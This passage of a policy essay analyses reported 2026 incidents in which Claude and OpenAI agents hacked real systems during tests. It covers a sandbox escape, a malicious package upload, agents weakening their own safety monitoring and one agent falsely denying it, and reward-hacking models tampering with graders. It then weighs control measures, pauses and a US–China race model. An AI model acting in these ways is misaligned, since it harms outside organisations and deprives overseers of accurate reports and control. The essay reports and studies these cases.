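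Trump's actions were also more cautious than his posts. Two weeks after he called an AI takeover a hoax, he had AI companies sign an accord that called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord also covered protection against AI systems getting unintended access to other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), which would make little sense if AI did only what people told it to.

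Most of this would fit a coherent position that engineers have not yet solved the problem of control but will solve it as they go. No official set it out in those terms. The position depends far more on the claim about fixing faults than on the claim about tools.

### Goals that people had set

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In these tests, known as capture the flag, the tester hides secret information on a target machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

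Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried the company most. Once online, the model needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it searched for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider, opened an account on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

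The other three incidents were less elaborate. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide its actions. Sacks's description therefore fits them well. The models accessed strangers' computers while pursuing an objective that people had set.

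People who worry about loss of control had predicted roughly this. Even the coffee-fetching machine that resists being switched off is pursuing a goal its owner gave it. Andreessen's point that software isn't alive isn't very reassuring, because Mythos 5 got into the database whether or not it wanted anything.

Sacks's phrase also obscures the gap between the objective that developers choose and what a model learns from it. During reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks called environments. If a task has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments with such loopholes.

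In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it, and attacked outside systems. It would also tamper with the program that scored it, and give advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The objective of getting high scores by any means had come out of the training. Nobody had set it, and the model had not chosen it in any ordinary sense.

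The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much, so the experiment shows a worst case. But the 80 flawed tasks were real, and some had already led models to cheat in actual training runs.

Sacks also described people prompting a model and checking its work at every step, but that description was out of date within a year. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models ran for about 10 to 34 hours, alternating between reasoning and acting with no human turn in between.

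### Faults that showed early

Vance offered another explanation for dangerous behaviour, saying the real risk was that people building AI tools were "not actually being careful about what they're doing". These incidents did involve plenty of carelessness. The testers had left the internet connected, and none of the instructions told the models which systems they were allowed to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of Opus 4.7's run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that better instructions would have helped.

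Anthropic took a similar view at first. When it disclosed the first three incidents in its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it described them as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook those targets for part of the simulation. By September the company was calling the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had kept going when continuing could cause harm.

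It reached this conclusion by rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from various points with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their written reasoning. People have to diagnose a fault before they can fix it, and Anthropic's first diagnosis was wrong even though it had full access to the records.

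Both faults had appeared before in milder forms. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had described Claude Fable 5 rationalising price-fixing in a business simulation and Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' login details. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fix-as-you-go approach requires faults to show early and companies to then correct them. These faults did show early, but neither company corrected them in time.

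OpenAI has published a longer list of incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the agents ran, and a company that looks harder will find more cases. The July attack on Hugging Face was more serious than Anthropic's incidents in one respect, because nobody had left a connection open for OpenAI's models. They used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed sandbox.

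An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Whatever the explanation, a false denial about monitoring is a bigger problem for correcting AI as it develops than a break-in, because correction depends on overseers finding out what happened.

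Anthropic found no concealment, which counts against this, but the finding covers only four incidents. It leaves out one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on a connection that testers had deliberately given it. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation with wide access to records and staff.

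Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The model's internal activity also provided weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Someone who relied on the model's own account would have been misled, although none of this amounts to a cover-up.

### Searching and repairing

The companies did find these faults, and how they found them is encouraging in some respects. After OpenAI disclosed its sandbox escape on 21 July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, it discovered a fourth, from January, in a batch of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2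 million transcripts this scan flagged and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

When a much wider search finds only what earlier searches found, there are probably few similar cases left. That is good evidence about break-ins that leave web addresses in a log, but weaker evidence about failures that leave no such trace or that the reviewing model would not recognise. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, until another company's announcement gave Anthropic a reason to look.

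Anthropic had also caught some problems before they reached anyone outside the company. In February 2026 its staff noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward for honesty. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, and returned those to use only after repairing them.

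It had needed the freeze because it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Even after the freeze, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use. A repair process that works well can still fall behind if the number of things to repair grows faster than the staff who check them. Companies that use AI to speed up their research should expect this, although they can also use AI for more of the checking.

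After the incidents, Anthropic added several protections. A new classifier monitors what a model is doing, and if the model tries to escape a test, it blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions. Anthropic says its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

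Newer models also behave better, but they still take harmful actions. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so the result doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

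Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it. Engineers often fix faults this way, before they know why the fix works. The method is less dependable when the fault returns in a different form, and Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

### The power to stop

OpenAI provided the best evidence that a company can pause its AI training. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

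OpenAI had changed its procedures by the time work resumed. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

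Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some were still waiting for manual review. These pauses were short, but they are evidence that commercial developers will sometimes stop work for safety.

However, the 35 seconds are counted from the moment of the order. In the incidents at Anthropic, models worked for hours before anyone outside the run knew that something was wrong, and a fast switch would have made no difference until someone decided to use it. The switch also works only on jobs that OpenAI is running. It could not have removed a malicious package from the fifteen systems that had installed it, or reached a copy of a model on somebody else's computers.

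Trump's claim has a similar limit. He spoke of power over companies, and the June block on two of Anthropic's models showed that he has it. But an order to a company controls an AI system only while the company controls that system. Criminal law works by making people afraid of punishment, so it is no use on the system itself.

Vance came close to conceding this on the podcast. After telling developers to stop, he added that if the cat was already out of the bag, they should "build the defensive mechanism against Frankenstein". He complained that companies wanted tools to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models but could not get them. That demand is reasonable, and it implies that some dangerous capabilities can't be called back. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the scientist, and he is horrified by his creature only after he has brought it to life. Telling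 developers to stop helps if they can recognise the danger before that point.

Some members of Congress evidently thought that existing powers were not enough. JC Post's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026) reports that Democratic leaders planned to discuss a bipartisan proposal for an AI "Kill Switch" in mid-September, while the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted Trump to take the lead. A legal duty to maintain a working off switch would at least let an inspector check something that Trump asked the public to take on trust, but it would not guarantee that anyone would use the switch in time.

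### Failures that people can see and undo

Vance's preference for trying what has worked before has good historical support. Engineers made flying safe largely by investigating crashes, and a rulebook written before the first crash would have missed many of the real causes. Rules against imagined faults can waste money and distract people from real ones. The repairs of 2026 also seem to support his approach, since the companies learned more from a few real incidents than they had from their tests.

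Correcting faults as they appear works for aircraft because crashes are obvious and engineers can redesign the next aeroplane. Success in correcting today's AI systems is not evidence that the approach will keep working unless later failures are also visible and reversible. A company that repairs 99 faults out of 100 has an excellent record if the last one only loses some data, but if that fault lets a system copy itself to computers that nobody can find, the other repairs do nothing to limit the damage.

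A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If, for illustration, the chance of a failure beyond repair were 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would be 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. Fixing problems as they arise would probably look like a complete success for the whole decade, even though the risk in the eleventh year would be the same as in the first. The record would be better evidence about frequent, minor faults, the kind companies have mostly been repairing.

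The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Anthropic found an example when it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have caught its other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The live monitors did better. Several different monitors will probably not all fail at once, though those built from similar models may share a weakness.

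The assumption that people can reverse the harm has been more accurate so far. The incidents harmed a small number of organisations, each involved at most a small group of agents, and people regained control. Amodei doubts that this will last. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more if nobody added guardrails. Amodei wants a slower pace, and the period in his forecast doesn't begin until March 2027. But such an attack would be much harder to undo, because the agents might also take over the computers people would use to respond.

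Waiting to act until the signs get worse, as someone who shares Vance's view might propose, works only if somebody decides in advance which signs count. Vance promised to build on existing law "if it doesn't work", but he gave no test for when it had stopped working. He spoke two months after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so he evidently did not regard those break-ins as enough. Without a stated threshold, officials could keep raising the standard for acting until a failure was too large to ignore, and nobody may be able to reverse a failure that large.

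## Whether winning a race makes sense if AI may escape control

Even officials who thought the warning signs were serious enough to act on might refuse to slow down, because China could keep developing AI. American officials have made this argument since 2025, and some people who take loss of control seriously also accept it.

### What Vance and Trump argued

In May 2025 Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He described AI as an "arms race" with China and worried that if only America paused, it might find itself "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", as The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* quotes him. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.)

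Vance at least treated a pause as conceivable and gave a specific reason for doubting it, but other statements, including his own, were less hesitant. Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, whose title quotes Vance, reports that he told the radio host Glenn Beck that AI dominance was critical for military defence. David Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" to justify exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. By September 2026 President Trump had shortened the argument to "Whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted by Garekar).

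The argument for racing is that America must not slow down because the most capable AI will give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage, China will keep building even if America slows down, and Chinese dominance would be worse than the risks of going fast.

This assumes that the winner controls what it builds. Douthat had asked about AI escaping control, but Vance answered that he feared AI under Chinese control. If nobody could direct a system, Beijing could not use it to enslave Americans, and the United States would gain nothing by building it first.

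A better version of the race argument allows for some doubt about control. It holds that a country has room to be careful only if it is ahead of its rival. Anthropic argues along these lines in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, which says that democracies must lead, that they have a substantial lead in computing power, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. But a lead makes AI safer only if the country is willing to give up some of it to work on safety. Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead, which is different from using it to make AI safer.

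Some critics doubt that there is such a race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that a winner-takes-all view has taken hold in Washington and raises the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. The Economist contrasts America's hope that AI will secure its superpower status with China's interest in using AI for production. If the Chinese government mainly wants better factories, it may have less reason to rush to build the most dangerous systems, though it could change its mind if it saw a decisive advantage within reach.

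### An illustration with two states

A small example shows how much depends on the chance of disaster. The numbers are invented, and the example is only an illustration.

Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race or restrain their AI development. If only one races, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. Restraint costs a state 5, mostly in delayed benefits. A disaster costs each state 100, whoever caused it. The probability of disaster is *p* if anyone races and *p*/5 if both restrain. State A's expected results are then:

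| | B races | B restrains |
|---|---|---|
| A races | −100*p* | 10 − 100*p* |
| A restrains | −15 − 100*p* | −5 − 20*p* |

If B races, A does better by racing too. Restraint would leave A worse off by 15 (5 for restraint and 10 for falling behind) without reducing the risk, since B's racing is enough to cause it. This holds for every value of *p*, so even a government that expects a disaster will race if it is sure that its rival will.

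Both states prefer joint restraint to a joint race when

−5 − 20*p* > −100*p*, so 80*p* > 5, so *p* > 6.25%.

But each may still be tempted to cheat. If B restrains, A does better by keeping its side of the bargain only when

−5 − 20*p* > 10 − 100*p*, so 80*p* > 15, so *p* > 18.75%.

Below 6.25%, the two states would race even if they trusted each other completely, and Vance's conclusion is right. Between 6.25% and 18.75%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off with a deal, but each would gain by breaking it, so neither can rely on the other's promise without a way to check it. Above 18.75%, neither wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word, because the extra risk of disaster outweighs the advantage. They can still end up racing, because each will race if it expects the other to.

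A and B need less trust in each other as the danger, *p*, grows. A should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is greater than 0.1875/*p*. That threshold is 75% when *p* is 25% and 37.5% when *p* is 50%.

Changing the assumptions one at a time moves the thresholds a good deal:

| Change to the example | Both prefer joint restraint above | Neither gains by cheating above |
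|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Restraint costs 10, not 5 | 12.5% | 25% |
| A sole racer gains 30, not 10 | 6.25% | 43.75% |
| Joint restraint only halves the risk | 10% | 30% |
| Disaster costs 1,000, not 100 | 0.625% | 1.875% |
| Falling behind costs 100, not 10 | 6.25% | 18.75% |

Two people who agree on the chance of disaster could still disagree about a treaty, because one thinks restraint would do little to reduce that chance or that winning would bring enormous benefits. Someone who considers human extinction thousands of times worse than losing a race will want restraint at a probability of disaster that others would ignore.

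The last row reflects Vance's fear by assuming that falling behind China would be ten times worse than in the original example. Neither threshold changes, because nobody falls behind in a deal that both sides keep. But A would need more trust in B. At a *p* of 50%, A would have to be about 81% confident that B would keep the deal, instead of 37.5%. The fear of being "enslaved" is therefore a good reason to insist on strict verification, but not a reason to prefer a race to a deal that holds.

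The example also treats a joint race as a draw. A state certain of winning would gain 10 from the race, and would prefer joint restraint only if *p* exceeded 18.75%. Trump has said that America is leading "by a lot", so he may see the choice this way, but racing would still be a bet that the winner can control its AI.

Racing is always the best reply to racing only because the example assumes that one reckless state is as dangerous as two. If a single racer created a risk of 0.6*p*, midway between the risks when neither state races and when both do, then above a *p* of 37.5% each state would do better to show restraint whatever its rival did. It is hard to say which assumption is more realistic, because two racing states have twice as many chances to make a fatal mistake, but one state's mistake might be enough for AI to escape control.

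Both states also have to believe in the danger. If A thinks *p* is 2% and B thinks it is 30%, A will race anyway, and B, knowing this, will race too. So even if China sincerely believed in the risk, that would do little good while the American president called it a hoax, and the same would be true with the countries reversed.

### Refusing a treaty while accepting the danger

A government could lack confidence that people can control AI, think the chance of disaster was high, and still refuse a treaty. It could object that nobody can verify compliance, that rivals would cheat, or that an international authority might abuse its power.

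Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But finding a data centre reveals little about what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Research on better algorithms is even harder to see. An inspector who got close enough to verify compliance would also see secrets worth stealing. The United States had raised the same objection to biological inspections.

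There are ideas for getting around this. *Nathan Goes to China #3*, the notes to a Cognitive Revolution podcast on a possible US–China deal, mentions confidential computing for auditors, in which hardware runs an agreed check on private data and reveals only the result. An auditor could then learn whether a company had kept to a limit without seeing how its model works. The Toda Peace Institute wants the UN General Assembly to start a dedicated process on verifying frontier AI. The process would draw on decades of arms control experience to design checks that work "during periods of rivalry and low trust".

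Proposals to design checks on compliance with AI limits show that nobody has a finished system. A government that refused to sign a binding limit in 2025 because it believed it could not check compliance was probably right about that.

But verification does not have to be perfect. Suppose inspectors in the example catch half of all cheating before it produces any advantage, and the other state starts racing too whenever they do. Cheating then gains 5 on average instead of 10, and the probability above which neither state gains by cheating drops from 18.75% to 12.5%. Catching 80% would lower it to 8.75%. The objection also depends on the current state of verification technology, which funding can improve. A government that believed in the danger but refused to sign because of poor verification would presumably pay for research on it and say what standard would be good enough. Trump did offer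 something similar for biological weapons.

Even perfect detection of cheating would not stop a rival that is willing to be caught. China could sign an agreement, deliberately fall behind for a year while it built up its chip industry, and then withdraw. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written earlier in 2026 that if the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he could not see how anyone would convince them to stop.

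Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the belief that China won't slow down if America does. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls it "complete BS" and one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. Nobody has tested this belief, because neither country has offered the other a limit to accept or reject. President Xi has said that AI must remain under human control, but he could say so without giving anything up. In September 2026, PBS News wrote in the headline of *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* that each government sees the other as the problem.

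The best reply is probably that a government that cheats on this kind of treaty, unlike one that cheats on a trade deal, also raises its own risk of disaster. If the Chinese leadership believed that, it would have its own reasons to comply. If it was confident that its engineers could control whatever they built, it might well cheat, and then the objection succeeds. Sharing evidence about loss of control with a rival government therefore reduces its temptation to cheat, which makes such evidence useful to diplomats as well as engineers.

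A lead also makes it less risky to agree to a pause, because a country that is several months ahead and discovers a violation can resume work before its rival passes it. By Trump's account of the lead, the United States is better placed than any other country to take that risk.

Michael Kratsios had warned the UN that centralised control of AI could serve tyranny. This is a serious objection to the Toda Peace Institute's plan, which would give authority "to certify, and where necessary restrict" the most dangerous systems to a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition. The institute wants the UN to work with regional organisations and independent assessors, which would spread the power, but somebody would still have to make the final decision about a model.

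A treaty doesn't need such a body, however. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's missile sites, and neither gave an international agency the power to approve its weapons. An AI agreement could work the same way between the two countries that build most frontier models. But every other country would depend on a deal it had no part in, so the institute wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set the standards.

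Someone who fears tyranny also has to compare the agency with the winner of a race. A country or company that won and controlled what it had built would have far more power than an inspectorate. According to Sunil, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that the result could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. Altman described this and losing control of the future to AI as two dangers with a "narrow middle path" between them.

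### The call for a slowdown

Events in September 2026 tested which of these grounds American officials relied on. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he thought more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

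Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He did not ask anyone to stop training. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

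His plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
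3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by Saturday night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated support. An open letter on pacing has more than 1,100 signatories from AI labs, according to the notes to *Nathan Goes to China #3*. Agreeing with the essay did not commit a company to anything, and only Anthropic had bound itself to any of what it proposed. But the other chief executives had little to gain from endorsing a rival's plan.

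### How Trump, Vance, Sacks and Huang answered

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier developers use. Parekh places Huang's dissent two days before the essay, so it was strictly a prior disagreement rather than a reply. The other answers came within four days. The four men mixed denial of the risk, distrust of the companies' motives and fear of China:

| | Denial of the risk | Distrust of motive | Fear of China |
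|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | "It's a hoax" | A "SICK conspiracy" | "Whoever wins AI, wins" |
| Vance | Americans should not be "scared of anything" | "A Trojan horse" | America should stay ahead |
| Sacks | Worry was "becoming a panic" | Regulatory capture and fear of lawsuits | Not part of his reported reply |
| Huang | The risks are overblown | Not part of his reported view | Not part of his reported view |

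Only the denials would settle the matter if true, because a slowdown has nothing to prevent if *p* is close to zero. But Trump gave no evidence for his denial, and neither he nor Huang is disinterested. Trump wants to keep the American lead, and a slowdown would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Vance was milder and accepted that any technology has risks.

Distrust made up more of the replies, but it isn't evidence about *p* either way. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026) reports that Trump treated any effort to limit the technology as part of the conspiracy. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. If the rules would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, they can't be asking for them for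 profit, and their request looks more sincere. But if the rules would protect the two companies from competitors, Trump is wrong about the bankruptcy.

Sacks answered more carefully, writing that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he supported their "decision to be responsible", but they should stop pretending to need permission. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, took this as showing that the companies' request was insincere. Sacks added that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, since they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

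That may well be true, but a company has massive exposure only if its product could do massive damage. So Sacks was conceding that misuse is a serious danger while disputing the companies' motives for raising it. His advice to slow down unilaterally also ignores the race he had invoked a year earlier.

Distrust also came from outside the administration. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes the executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection and complains that they present themselves as passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. But he also calls the China argument a "canard", so he evidently suspects Amodei's motives without accepting the administration's reasons for going fast.

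Fear of China is the most serious of the three answers, because it still applies when *p* is high. It also exposes a weakness in Amodei's plan. He wrote that a coordinated strategy could gain time without sacrificing the American lead. But if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the most time they can gain before China catches up is the length of their lead. Suppose the lead is eight months and American developers halve their pace. After sixteen months, they will have made eight months' progress and the Chinese sixteen, so the two will be level and the slowdown will have gained eight months.

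The best Chinese open models trail by only some months, so democracies acting alone could hardly gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for. They might gain more time if Chinese developers progress partly by copying American models, since slowing American development would then slow China's too, or if export controls keep Chinese developers from getting advanced chips. Otherwise Amodei needs his third step, an agreement with China. The Toda Peace Institute made a similar criticism from the opposite political direction. It thought Amodei was right about the scale of the challenge, but that governance of such large risks had to extend beyond one coalition of democracies.

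Vance's question to Douthat was therefore a good one and worth trying to answer. If officials had refused mainly because China might not slow down, it would have been natural to ask whether it would, and on what terms each side could check the other. Trump met Xi less than two weeks after the essay. They agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents, but neither government announced that they had discussed a limit. Trump had already called the danger a hoax, so he had no reason to bring up a limit.

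The fear of China is no objection to Amodei's first step, because evaluators inside a company don't slow it down much. The government could require them at every frontier developer and lose little of the American lead, unless an evaluator leaked something. Officials would also get a better idea of what *p* is, and some practice with the kind of inspection a treaty would need.

In a second essay in December, Amodei went further and proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version internally, Parekh reported on 3 December. An American law of this kind would bind only developers within its reach, so it too would reduce their lead over Chinese developers. A single two-week delay would take very little from a lead measured in months, but delays at each of many rounds of self-improvement could add up to more than the whole lead. Congress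 would have to decide whether to accept that risk before China had agreed to anything similar.
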